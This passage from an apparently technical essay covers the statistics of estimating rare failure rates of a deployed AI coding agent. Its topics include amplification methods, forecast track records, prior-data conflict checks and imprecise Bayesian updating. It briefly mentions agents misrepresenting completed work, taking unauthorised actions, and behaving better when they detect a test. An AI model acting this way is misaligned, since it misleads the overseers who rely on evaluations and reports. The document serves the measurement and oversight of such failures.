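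Other methods make the failure more common, measure its rate and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it produces more harmful responses. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate rates of about 0.0001 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 responses sampled directly from the original model would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of including a failure.

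Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, amplify failures by reversing the changes that safety training made to a model's token probabilities. In their main example, they trained a small model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. An amplified version failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. The token probabilities of those failures also show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with amplification. If g is this slope and d is the distance back to the original model on the amplification scale, the estimate is

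$$\log P_{\text{original}} = \log P_{\text{amplified}} - d\,g.$$

The effect of an error in the slope g grows with d. In the example d is 5.5, so a slope that is wrong by 0.1 changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7. The formula also assumes that the slope is constant. If the slope changes by 0.1 per unit of amplification, the estimate is off by a factor of about 4.5.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Of the other four, one was five times the direct count and another was about an eighth of it. Importance sampling from the same amplified samples was sometimes much less accurate. In one case, it gave about 1/77 of the true rate because the amplified model never produced the kind of failure that the original model did. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found this problem to be widespread. It tested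 ways of producing a model's rare behaviours on 21 tasks with known rates between 0.00001 and 0.1. No method was both light on compute and faithful to how the behaviours naturally occur, and the less faithful methods gave less accurate rates. It did not test ALE.

ALE has been tested on one small model, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. ALE also needs the token probabilities of two versions of the model. For a deployed agent, the failure rate on each prompt would still have to be averaged over the tasks that users bring. A hierarchical model such as HIP-LLM is one way to do this.

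### Setting the interval for the rate

Deployment Simulation has the track record closest to the coding agent's situation. Its estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5, which gives an interval of 0.000067 to 0.00015 around the released estimate of 0.0001. A bad-case error of a factor of 10 widens the interval to 0.00001 to 0.001.

The narrower interval excludes both ends of the reviewers' range, 0.00005 and 0.0002. A set of priors built on it would leave out views that panel members hold, so it could not show what their dispute implies. The interval is also too narrow given the method's record, because it uses the median error, and half of the method's forecasts missed by more than that.

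The reviewers' range allows a factor of two on either side. In the GPT-5.4 results of Williams and colleagues, 15 of the 20 actual rates were within a factor of two of the forecast, and the other five were above that range. Nineteen were within a factor of ten. These results support extending the interval further upwards than downwards, for example from 0.00005 to 0.001. They are not conclusive, because improvements to the replay could remove the bias towards low forecasts, and they come from one developer's chat models.

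Disagreement between forecasts is a poor guide to their error. Each of the 20 behaviours had two reasonable forecasts, one from Deployment Simulation and one from the previous model's rate. The actual rate lay between them in only four cases, including one where it equalled the simulated rate. An interval from half the lower forecast to twice the higher one would have contained the actual rate in 17 cases. Close agreement among the members of a panel is therefore not good evidence that a narrow interval is safe.

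The tenfold interval is cautious, but it gives little information before the audit because it only places the failure rate between one in 100,000 sessions and one in 1,000. Here the reviewers use 0.00005 to 0.0002 to express their dispute and the tenfold interval to check whether their conclusions survive a bad forecast. They need to fix both intervals before the audit. The audit's observed rate of 0.001 is exactly at the top of the tenfold interval, and widening the set after seeing that result would hide the conflict with the estimate.

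### Setting the interval for the strength

Track records can also show how many sessions an estimate is worth. For a rare failure, the standard deviation of a beta prior divided by its mean is close to 1/√(sy), where sy is the number of imagined failures. An analyst can therefore choose sy so that the prior is about as uncertain as past forecasts turned out to be. If the logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the matching value is

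$$sy = \frac{1}{e^{\sigma^2}-1}.$$

The table applies this to three records with y = 0.0001. It includes *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which repeated Deployment Simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024.

| Forecasting method | Record | σ | Imagined failures | Strength in sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
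| Deployment Simulation, recent conversations | Half of errors within 1.5 times | 0.60 | 2.3 | 23,000 |
| ALE, fixed prompts | 37 of 41 errors within 3 times | 0.67 | 1.8 | 18,000 |
| WildChat, older public conversations | 95% of errors within 11 times | 1.22 | 0.29 | 2,900 |

The strengths are rough, and the first is too high. With σ at 0.60, a 21-fold error should almost never happen, but one occurred among the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. ALE's figure applies only to the prompts that Reichherzer and colleagues tested, so a developer would have to reduce it before using it for real sessions.

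Comparing the two simulations suggests how much to discount tests that differ from real use. Both use essentially the same replay method, but replaying older conversations instead of recent ones cuts the strength to about an eighth. The discount should probably be larger for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agentic work, such as misrepresenting completed work, than in the others. This supports the sceptical reviewers, who count the coding agent's tests as only 1,000 sessions.

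Artificial tests should count for even less if the model can recognise them. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. An agent that behaves better when it detects a test could pass thousands of them without revealing much about how it behaves in deployment.

The number of test sessions is therefore a bad substitute for s. Suppose the developer had run a million replayed sessions and found 100 failures. Using these counts as the prior gives y = 0.0001 and s = 1,000,000, so five failures in 5,000 real sessions would raise the estimate only to 0.000104. That prior implies the test rate is accurate to within about 10%, but forecasts from such replays are typically off by 50%.

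Counting each test session as a fixed fraction of a real one does not solve the problem. If ten test sessions count as one real session, the developer can still reach any strength by running enough tests. More tests reduce the random error in the measured rate, but they cannot reduce the difference between tests and real use. With k_t failures found in testing, both kinds of error can enter the calculation:

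$$\frac{1}{sy} = \left(1+\frac{1}{k_t}\right)(1+c)-1.$$

Here c is e^(σ²) − 1, or about 0.44 for a typical error of 1.5 times. Two failures in 20,000 test sessions then give a strength of about 8,700, and 100 failures in a million give about 22,000. However many more sessions the developer runs, the strength cannot pass 23,000. (The published errors already include some random error, so the formula discounts slightly too much.)

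Using the raw count as the prior strength can also set it too low. ALE needed 1,024 graded attempts in its main example, but its record supports a strength of about 18,000 for the prompts it tested.

An analyst should not use the same track record in full for both intervals, because that counts one source of error twice. For the coding agent, the interval for y comes from the reviewers' disagreement about the rate, and the track records are a check on the reviewers' range for s. Their upper limit of 20,000 is close to what a good replay of recent use could justify. Their lower limit of 1,000 allows for the weaker evidence about agents.

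### Failures outside the record

These records describe errors in forecasting failures that had already been defined. Williams and colleagues also searched for new kinds of misbehaviour. Their audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it, but they ran this check in retrospect and it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses found nothing new. They designed it to find behaviours that occur at least 3 times in 100,000 responses, assuming it would detect any that appeared ten or more times. In coding sessions of 20 responses, a failure just below that threshold could affect about one session in 1,700.

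The records also omit failures that the grader misses. Deployment Simulation uses the same grader before and after release, so if the grader overlooks some form of unauthorised action, both rates will be too low and the forecast may still look accurate. Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on new tools, and multiplying 0.0001 by some factor cannot account for a kind of failure that the estimate never included. If the coding agent becomes able to send email, the developer needs a separate estimate for failures involving email. Until there is relevant evidence, Walley's model with unrestricted prior means is a better starting point than the old range.

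## Testing whether the deployment data contradict the estimate

The audit's observed rate of 0.001 is ten times the released estimate, but that ratio alone doesn't show a conflict. One failure in an audit of 1,000 sessions would also give a rate ten times the estimate, and if the true rate were 0.0001, about one in ten audits of that size would find at least one failure. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) instead measures how surprising the observed count would be if the prior were right.

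### The prior predictive check

Before the audit, a prior implies a probability for every possible number of failures. To find it, one averages the binomial probability of k failures over all rates, weighting each rate by its prior probability. For a beta prior, the result is the beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\,\frac{\Gamma(s)}{\Gamma(sy)\,\Gamma(s(1-y))}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(sy+k)\,\Gamma(s(1-y)+n-k)}{\Gamma(s+n)}.$$

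Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The check sums the probabilities of the observed count and every other count that is no more probable. A small total means the data would be surprising under the prior. In Evans and Moshonov's example, the prior mean is 0.2, the strength is 25 and there are ten trials. One success gives a total of 0.74, and nine successes give 0.0001.

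When failures are rare, two simpler formulas are accurate enough to work by hand:

$$P(0)\approx\left(\frac{s}{s+n}\right)^{sy},\qquad P(k+1)\approx P(k)\cdot\frac{sy+k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{n}{s+n}.$$

With y = 0.0001 and s = 20,000, sy is 2 and n/(s + n) is 0.2. The probability of no failures is then 0.8², or 0.64, and the probability of one failure is 0.64 × 2 × 0.2, or 0.256. The table gives the probabilities for higher failure counts, along with the results for a weaker prior and for a rate of exactly 0.0001.

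| Failures in 5,000 sessions | s = 1,000 | s = 20,000 | Rate exactly 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.836 | 0.640 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.256 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 5 or more | 0.032 | 0.0016 | 0.0002 |

The probabilities fall as the count rises, so the total for five failures is simply the bottom row.

### How the disputed strength affects the result

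The audit is about twenty times as surprising at the highest strength the reviewers allow as at the lowest. Both priors conflict with the data at a 5% threshold, but only the stronger one does at 1%. Across the reviewers' whole set, the total runs from 0.0003 (y = 0.00005, s = 20,000) to 0.067 (y = 0.0002, s = 1,000), so some priors in the set don't conflict with the data even at 5%. Anyone reporting that the audit "contradicts the prior" should therefore specify the prior and the threshold.

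Lowering the prior's strength further would not reconcile the released estimate with the audit. With the mean held at 0.0001, the probability of five or more failures is at most about 0.034 for any beta prior. For a prior of any shape with that mean, the probability is at most 0.1, because the mean implies an average of half a failure per audit, and the average would be higher if more than a tenth of audits had five or more failures.

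Evans and colleagues nevertheless recommend weakening the prior to resolve a conflict. Their method holds the most probable rate fixed rather than the mean, so weakening the prior in effect replaces the estimate. If the most probable rate is 0.0001 and the strength is about 1,000, the mean is 0.0011, eleven times the most probable rate, and five failures are unremarkable, with a total of 0.44.

More data would not settle the dispute over strength either. *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* (Evans and Jang, 2011) shows that as the sample grows, the total approaches the prior probability of rates whose prior density is no higher than that of the true rate. If the true rate is 0.001, the limit is about 4 in 100 million for the strong prior but 0.024 for the weak one, so an audit of any length would leave the sceptical reviewers only mildly surprised.

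*Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (Walter, Aslett and Coolen, 2016) uses a simpler definition for sets of priors, in which the data conflict with the set whenever the observed rate lies outside the interval of prior means. This definition makes it easier to work out how the range of estimates changes, but it is a poor test for rare failures. In an audit of 5,000 sessions, one failure gives a rate of 0.0002, at the edge of the reviewers' interval, and any other count, including zero, gives a rate outside it. If the true rate were exactly 0.0001, about 70% of such audits would count as conflicts. Evans and Moshonov considered a similar comparison, between the best-fitting rate and the prior, and rejected it because a small sample can be compatible with many other rates.

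### What a clean audit can contradict

For a mean of 0.0001, the total falls below 5% after three failures in 5,000 sessions at the higher strength and after four at the lower. A low count cannot contradict the estimate, because zero is the most probable count under every prior in the reviewers' set. The total after an audit with no failures is therefore 100%.

A clean audit does contradict a rate of 0.001. If the rate were exactly that, the probability of no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.007. (Evans and Moshonov's total would also include counts of 12 or more, which are individually less probable still, and would come to 0.012.)

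The number of failure-free sessions needed to contradict a given rate p follows from the same calculation. If c is the threshold, the audit must be long enough that

$$(1-p)^n \le c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln c}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For small p, this is about 3/p at a threshold of 5% (the rule of three) and 4.6/p at 1%. At 5%, the number of clean sessions required is 2,995 for a rate of 0.001, 14,978 for 0.0002, 29,956 for 0.0001 and 59,914 for 0.00005. Even if the developer's estimate were ten times too high, a clean audit of 5,000 sessions would therefore give almost no sign of it.

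These figures apply to an exact rate. A prior also gives some probability to much lower rates, so contradicting it takes longer. Setting the approximate formula for P(0) equal to c gives

$$n \approx s\left(c^{-1/(sy)}-1\right).$$

With y = 0.0001 and a threshold of 5%, a clean record contradicts the prior after about 69,000 sessions for s = 20,000. For s = 1,000 it takes about ten quadrillion sessions, because that prior already gives much of its probability to rates near zero. Evans and Moshonov's full check is even less likely to find a conflict. When the prior contains no more than one imagined failure, zero remains the most probable count however long the audit lasts, so a clean record never fails the check. Long clean records still lower the estimate through ordinary updating.

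The check can also miss estimates that are too low. Suppose the reviewers agree in advance to treat three or more failures as a conflict, which is the 5% rule for s = 20,000. If the true rate were 0.001, about 87% of audits of 5,000 sessions would find at least three failures. If it were 0.0003, three times the released estimate, only about 19% would. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right to within a factor of three.

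### Checking the binomial model first

Evans and Moshonov insist on testing the model of the data before the prior. If sessions do not fail independently at a constant rate, the beta-binomial probabilities are wrong and a small total is weak evidence about the prior. They also prove that the two tests use different parts of the data. Under the binomial model, only the number of failures bears on the prior. Once that number is fixed, the order in which failures occurred has the same distribution under every prior, so the order is useful only for testing the model.

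For the coding agent, the auditors should check whether the five failures cluster. If they divide the audit into ten equal blocks beforehand, the chance that all five land in the same block is about 1 in 10,000 under the binomial model. Such a cluster would suggest a single cause, and the auditors would have to correct for linked failures before asking whether the prior was wrong.

The total also depends on the rule for ending the audit, unlike Walley's interval for the failure rate. Evans and Moshonov show this with a uniform prior. If the auditors fix the number of sessions, all failure counts are equally probable under that prior, so the total is 1 whatever they find. If they stop at the kth failure, the total is k/n, which is 0.001 when the fifth failure comes in session 5,000. For the developer's prior with s = 20,000, the total is instead higher if the auditors stopped at the fifth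 failure (about 0.13) than if they fixed the number of sessions (0.0016). Under this prior the fifth failure might take hundreds of thousands of sessions to arrive, and the total includes the probability of each of those very long waits because none is more probable than a wait of exactly 5,000.

A one-sided test avoids the difficulty, because five or more failures in 5,000 sessions is the same event as a fifth failure by session 5,000. Its probability is therefore 0.0016 under either plan. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for constructing such tests. The method places the prior in a larger family and measures how quickly the log-probability of the data would rise if the prior moved in a chosen direction. It then computes how often data generated from the original prior would produce a rise at least as steep.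 If the direction is a higher prior mean, the result is the same 0.0016.

The method also gives 0.0016 for an audit of fixed length when the direction is a lower strength with the mean held fixed. So we cannot tell from one count of failures whether the prior mean was too low or the prior strength was too high.

### Five explanations for a conflict

A small total shows that the prior and the audit fit badly together, but it doesn't show why. Nott and colleagues argue that the right response depends on the cause. For a deployed AI system, the auditors need to distinguish between at least five explanations before they update anything.

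| Explanation | An observation that would point to it | Consequence for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A second audit of the same agent, with similar users, finds no failures | Keep the set of priors and pool the audits |
| Wrong estimate | A recount of the pre-release records finds failures that the first count missed | Rebuild the prior from the corrected records |
| Changed use | The failures come from a kind of task that the tests rarely included, and other tasks fail at about the expected rate | Estimate a rate for each kind of task |
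| Changed model | The failures begin when the developer updates the model, its instructions or its tools | Treat the updated agent as a different system |
| Changed detection | The audit's detector, run on old test records, flags sessions that the earlier one passed | Count both sets of sessions with the same detector |

A second audit would be quite informative about whether chance explains the conflict. Finding no failures in another 5,000 sessions is about 90 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.0001 as at 0.001. But the first audit's five failures are about 1,100 times as probable at 0.001 as at 0.0001, so a clean second audit would still leave the combined evidence favouring 0.001 by about 12 to 1.

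With only five failures, it is hard to tell the other explanations apart. Suppose the developer updated the model halfway through the audit. If the update made no difference, all five failures would still come after it in 1 audit out of 32, and at least four would in 6 out of 32. Seeing four of the five after the update is therefore no reason to blame it. It is usually more productive to read the five sessions closely and rerun them, for example with the old model or in the original test environment, than to look for patterns in their dates.

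Several explanations can be true at once, and some can hide a conflict between the deployment data and the estimate. If new users bring riskier tasks while a new detector misses half the failures, the audit's failure count may match the released estimate by accident. The auditors should therefore compare the detector, model version and mix of tasks with those in the pre-release tests, even when the count agrees with the estimate.

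### Choosing a new prior after seeing the conflict

If the reviewers move the prior mean to 0.001 because of the audit result and then update the new prior with the same audit, they count the audit twice. With the strength kept at 20,000, the new prior contains 20 imagined failures. Updating it gives 25 failures in 25,000 sessions and a 95% interval of about 0.00065 to 0.0014, while the audit alone gives 0.0003 to 0.0023. The narrower interval is unjustified because the imagined failures came from the audit.

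The same prior would be legitimate if a recount of the pre-release records had found 20 failures instead of 2. Nott and colleagues give a similar example, in which a conflict prompts an investigation that shows somebody misreported the data behind the prior. The new prior then rests on the corrected records, even though the conflict prompted the check. The recount should cover both the sessions that originally passed and those that failed, because looking for errors in only one direction will tend to move the prior towards the audit result.

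When no such discovery explains the conflict, Evans and Moshonov call simple changes to the prior "hard to justify scientifically". They prefer to collect more data until the prior has little effect, which they judge by comparing the most probable rate under the disputed prior with the one under a uniform prior. After the audit, the most probable rate is 0.00024 under the disputed prior and 0.001 under the uniform prior. If failures continued at a rate of 0.001, the audit would have to reach about 170,000 sessions before the two values differed by less than 0.0001.

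A developer who has to decide sooner could use the fallback in *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012). Evans and Jang start with the prior that best reflects current knowledge. If it conflicts with the data, they replace it with one that would produce conflicts less often, and check again. In their binomial example, a uniform prior always meets this condition. The reviewers could name the replacement before the audit, for instance Walley's model with s = 2, so that the five failures could not influence the choice.

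Drug trials provide a precedent for fixing the prior in advance. In draft guidance summarized in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the US drug regulator, the FDA, asks companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol and to document how they built it. In the guidance itself, the FDA calls a prespecified prior "always critical". It also expects designers to calculate how a trial would perform under a range of other plausible priors. The reviewers could similarly compute beforehand how often their check would detect a rate of 0.0003 or 0.001.

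Some Bayesians object that a prior expresses a person's beliefs, and that surprising data do not oblige anyone to give those beliefs up. Evans and Moshonov accept this, but reply that a conflict is still worth knowing about, especially when other people will rely on the results. That applies to a published failure rate. A conflict also matters when there are enough data to outweigh the prior, because it shows that the method behind the estimate went wrong, and the developer may be about to use the same method for the next release.

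Although the reviewers fix the set in advance, they can still change it later if they find a reason to. They can report the results from the original set next to those from the revised one, with the reason for the change and its date. They can then test the revised set on sessions they did not use to revise it.

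## Updating the set and measuring how the range widens

Before the audit, the reviewers fixed a set of beta priors with a mean y between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and a strength s between 1,000 and 20,000 sessions. The generalised Bayes rule turns these priors into a set of posteriors. A surprising audit widens the gap between the lowest and highest posterior means only if the original set contains more than one strength.

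### A single strength

Suppose all the reviewers accept the same s and disagree only about the prior mean, which runs from $\underline{y}$ to $\overline{y}$. The posterior mean, (sy + k)/(s + n), rises with y, so the two ends of the range come from the two ends of the prior interval. The width is

$$\frac{s\overline{y}+k}{s+n}-\frac{s\underline{y}+k}{s+n}=\frac{s(\overline{y}-\underline{y})}{s+n}.$$

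The number of failures, k, cancels out of the width, so it only moves the range up or down. With s = 20,000 and 5,000 sessions, the range is 0.00008 to 0.0002 after one failure and 0.00024 to 0.00036 after five. Both ranges have a width of 0.00012, down from 0.00015 before the audit. Five failures contradict every prior of this strength at the 5% threshold, yet they leave the reviewers as close to agreement as one failure would.

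Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*, show that fixed-strength sets have this defect in a wide class of models. Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, gives an example with ten measurements of an unknown quantity, a prior mean that ranges from 3 to 4, and a prior strength of 5. If the measurements average 4, the posterior mean ranges from 3.67 to 4. If they average 8, far outside the prior interval, it ranges from 6.33 to 6.67, which is no wider.

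### Several strengths

To fix this, Walter and Augustin let the strength vary as well, from $\underline{s}$ to $\overline{s}$. They call the result a generalised iLUCK-model, short for "imprecise linearly updated conjugate prior knowledge". The name covers any model in which the posterior mean is a weighted average of a prior mean and a summary of the data, as it is here. Walley had already used a set with varying strength for binomial data in 1991. In Walter's example, with strengths from 1 to 25, the posterior mean ranges from 3.29 to 4 when the measurements average 4, and from 4.43 to 7.64 when they average 8. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) uses sets of the same kind for the lifetimes of machine components.

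To find the ends of the range, it helps to see how the posterior mean changes with each parameter:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\,\frac{sy+k}{s+n}=\frac{s}{s+n},\qquad
\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\,\frac{sy+k}{s+n}=\frac{n\,(y-k/n)}{(s+n)^2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $y$ is always positive, so the lowest posterior mean comes from $\underline{y}$ and the highest from $\overline{y}$. The sign of the derivative with respect to prior strength depends on the data, because a stronger prior keeps the posterior mean closer to $y$. This raises the mean if $y$ is above the observed rate and lowers it if $y$ is below. The lowest and highest posterior means therefore occur at the following corners of the set.

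| Observed rate k/n | Lowest posterior mean | Highest posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Below the prior interval | $\underline{y}$ with $\underline{s}$ | $\overline{y}$ with $\overline{s}$ |
| Inside the prior interval | $\underline{y}$ with $\overline{s}$ | $\overline{y}$ with $\overline{s}$ |
| Above the prior interval | $\underline{y}$ with $\overline{s}$ | $\overline{y}$ with $\underline{s}$ |

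The weakest priors affect the range only when the observed rate is outside the prior interval. One end of the range then comes from a weak prior, which the data shift easily, and the other from a strong prior, which they shift less. Adding weighted mixtures of the priors to the set changes neither end, because a mixture's posterior mean is an average of posterior means already in the range.

### The width formula

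Suppose the observed rate is above the interval, as it is in the audit. The highest posterior mean then uses $\underline{s}$ and the lowest uses $\overline{s}$. We can split the gap between them into two steps. The first goes from the lowest mean to the one for $\overline{y}$ with the same strength, $\overline{s}$. The fixed-strength formula gives its length. The second step keeps $\overline{y}$ and lowers the strength from $\overline{s}$ to $\underline{s}$. A prior of strength s gives the audit a weight of n/(s + n), so this step increases the audit's weight by

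$$\frac{n}{\underline{s}+n}-\frac{n}{\overline{s}+n}=\frac{n(\overline{s}-\underline{s})}{(\underline{s}+n)(\overline{s}+n)}.$$

The posterior mean therefore moves by this fraction of the distance between $\overline{y}$ and the observed rate. The same argument works in mirror image when the observed rate is below the interval. If d is the distance from k/n to the nearest point of the prior interval, or zero if k/n is inside it, the total width is

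$$\frac{\overline{s}(\overline{y}-\underline{y})}{\overline{s}+n}
\;+\;d\cdot\frac{n(\overline{s}-\underline{s})}{(\underline{s}+n)(\overline{s}+n)}.$$

Walter and Coolen give this formula, and Walter traces it to Walley's book. The first term shrinks as n grows, regardless of the audit result. The second term is zero when the observed rate is inside the interval or when all the priors in the set have the same strength.

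For the coding agent, the first term is again 0.00012. The weakest prior gives the audit a weight of 5/6 and the strongest gives it 1/5, a difference of 0.633. With five failures, the observed rate is 0.0008 above the interval, so the second term is 0.633 × 0.0008, or about 0.00051, and the width is 0.00063.

| Failures in 5,000 sessions | Range with s = 20,000 | Range with s from 1,000 to 20,000 | Width | Highest ÷ lowest |
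|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 0.00005 to 0.0002 | 0.00005 to 0.0002 | 0.00015 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.00004 to 0.00016 | 0.000008 to 0.00016 | 0.00015 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.00008 to 0.0002 | 0.00008 to 0.0002 | 0.00012 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.00012 to 0.00024 | 0.00012 to 0.00037 | 0.00025 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.00024 to 0.00036 | 0.00024 to 0.00087 | 0.00063 | 3.6 |

(The last two columns refer to the set with several strengths.)

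The range after five failures contains neither the released estimate of 0.0001 nor the observed rate of 0.001. It is a range of posterior means, each of which lies between a prior mean and the observed rate, and it leaves out the uncertainty within each posterior. Combining the central 95% intervals of every posterior in the set gives a range from about 0.00009 to 0.0018, which includes both rates.

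The corner rule applies to posterior means and can fail for the limits of such intervals, because the limits also depend on the posterior's strength. After a clean audit, the highest upper limit in the set is about 0.00037, from a prior with mean $\overline{y}$ and a strength of about 7,500. The corners with $\overline{y}$ give only 0.00035 and 0.00025. Walter warns that such quantities may require searching the whole set.

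### Absolute and relative width

Whether the audit widened the range depends on how one measures width. After five failures, the difference between the highest and lowest means is about four times what it was before the audit. But the ratio of the highest mean to the lowest fell from 4 to 3.6, so the reviewers' means are slightly closer together on a logarithmic scale.

An audit of 5,000 sessions that finds no failures has the opposite effect. The difference between the highest and lowest estimates hardly changes, at 0.00015, but their ratio rises from 4 to 19. A reviewer with y = 0.00005 and s = 1,000 began with 0.05 imagined failures in 1,000 sessions, and the audit cuts that reviewer's estimate to a sixth of its former value. A reviewer with y = 0.0002 and s = 20,000 began with 4 imagined failures in 20,000 sessions, and the same audit lowers that estimate by only a fifth.

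If still no failures are observed as n increases, this ratio keeps growing towards the ratio of the imagined failures, which is 4 to 0.05, or 80. Meanwhile, both estimates approach zero, and so does the difference between them.

The ratio behaves differently once an audit of 5,000 sessions finds at least one failure. As the number of failures grows, the imagined failures matter less, and the ratio approaches (20,000 + 5,000)/(1,000 + 5,000), or about 4.2. It passes its original value of 4 only when the audit finds 20 failures. Measured by this ratio, the set therefore barely reacts when the observed failure rate is higher than the priors imply.

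The conclusion also changes if the reviewers count sessions per failure instead of failures per session. Before the audit, they expected one failure in every 5,000 to 20,000 sessions, a gap of 15,000. After an audit with five failures, the range is about 1,150 to 4,170, and the gap shrinks to about 3,000. After an audit with no failures, the gap instead grows to almost 114,000.

The appropriate scale depends on the question. If each failure does about the same harm, expected harm is proportional to the failure rate, so the absolute difference matters. Over a million sessions, the reviewers' estimates differed by 150 failures before the audit and by about 630 after it. Someone asking whether the agent is closer to one failure in a thousand sessions or one in a hundred thousand needs the ratio. The theorem that conflict widens the range applies to absolute differences between posterior means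 and does not carry over to other scales.

### Why a clean audit counts as a conflict

After a clean audit, the distance d is positive because the observed rate of zero is below 0.00005, the lower end of the interval of expected rates. The prior predictive check finds no conflict because, unlike d, it takes chance into account.

In an audit of fewer than 5,000 sessions, d is always positive, because even one failure gives a rate above the reviewers' interval and no failures give a rate below it. In an audit of 50,000 sessions, d is zero if there are 3 to 10 failures.

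Walter and colleagues' definition of conflict has the same weakness, and Walter criticises its abruptness in his thesis. He points out that a single trial almost always counts as a conflict, because its observed rate is either 0 or 1. He also calls it "somewhat picky" to see a conflict in 7 successes out of 10 when the highest prior mean was 0.6. Walter and Augustin considered requiring d to exceed some positive threshold, but they preferred a threshold of zero, the point at which the range begins to widen.

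For the coding agent, the effect on the width is small. After a clean audit, d is at most 0.00005, so 0.633 times d is at most about 0.00003, which is just enough to cancel the shrinkage in the first term. The lower end of the range changes more, falling to 0.000008 because the set contains weak priors with low means.

Reviewers who find that fall unreasonable can choose a different set. Walter describes one that starts from a hypothetical audit. The analyst asks what range the reviewers would want after some unsurprising result, and then chooses the prior means at each strength to produce it. Suppose they want a range of 0.00004 to 0.00016 after 5,000 clean sessions. A prior of strength s must then have a mean between

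$$\frac{(s+5{,}000)\times 0.00004}{s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{(s+5{,}000)\times 0.00016}{s}.$$

These limits are 0.00005 and 0.0002 for s = 20,000, which match the reviewers' original interval. For s = 1,000, they are 0.00024 and 0.00096. Walter calls this the anteater shape because the set is broad at low strengths and tapers as strength increases.

The set is now built so that a clean audit gives a ratio of 4. Five failures give a range of 0.00024 to 0.00099, so the set still responds strongly to a high failure rate. But it assumes that anyone who gives the pre-release tests little weight also expects a higher failure rate. That may well describe a reviewer who distrusts the tests because they were too easy, but it excludes a sceptic who thinks 0.0001 is a reasonable guess based on poor evidence.

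### How the range changes as sessions accumulate

The second term of the width formula first rises and then falls as the audit gets longer. For a fixed distance d, the multiplier is

$$\frac{n(\overline{s}-\underline{s})}{(\underline{s}+n)(\overline{s}+n)}
=\frac{\overline{s}-\underline{s}}{\,n+\underline{s}+\overline{s}+\underline{s}\,\overline{s}/n\,}.$$

The multiplier is largest when n + $\underline{s}\,\overline{s}$/n is smallest, which happens at

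$$n=\sqrt{\underline{s}\,\overline{s}}.$$

For prior strengths of 1,000 and 20,000, the weakest and strongest priors differ most in how far they have moved toward the observed rate at about 4,500 sessions. By then, the weak priors have mostly followed the data and the strong ones have not. The difference is small with far fewer sessions, because even the weakest priors stay close to their starting points, and with far more, because even the strongest move close to the observed rate.

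The audit of 5,000 sessions is therefore almost exactly the length at which a conflict widens this range most. Its multiplier is 0.633, and the largest possible is 0.634. That maximum depends only on the ratio of the priors' strengths. It would be 1/3 if the strongest prior were worth four times as many sessions as the weakest, and 0.82 if the ratio were a hundred.

The total width peaks slightly earlier, because the first term shrinks from the start. If failures continue at a rate of 0.001, the width is greatest after about 3,900 sessions.

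| Sessions | Failures | Range of posterior means | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 to 0.0002 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00010 to 0.00060 | 0.00050 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.00024 to 0.00087 | 0.00063 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.00053 to 0.00096 | 0.00044 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.00084 to 0.00099 | 0.00015 |

With d = 0.0008, the formula gives the original width of 0.00015 at n = 0 and again at n ≈ 100,300. The developer would thus need about 100,000 sessions, twenty times the length of the audit, to bring the reviewers' estimates as close together in absolute terms as they were at the start. The reviewers would still have learned a great deal, since they would all place the rate between 0.0008 and 0.001.

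The reviewers must keep the whole set between audits to get these results. Suppose they split the audit into two halves of 2,500 sessions, and all five failures occur in the first. After the first half, the posterior means run from 0.00027 to 0.0015 and the strengths from 3,500 to 22,500. If the reviewers record only these two intervals and treat every combination of mean and strength within them as a new prior, updating on the second half gives a range of 0.00016 to 0.0013. Updating the original priors on both halves gives 0.00024 to 0.00087, as before.

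The extra width comes from combinations of mean and strength that did not exist after the first half. For example, the posterior mean of 0.0015 belonged to the weakest prior, but the new set also pairs it with the greatest strength. Walter (2010), in *“Strong happiness” and other properties of certain imprecise probability models*, shows that the shortcut can never narrow the range, and widens it when the two batches move the estimate in opposite directions. A difference between the two calculations therefore indicates that the batches conflict. If the order of the sessions carries no information, this difference is not a reason to use the wider range.

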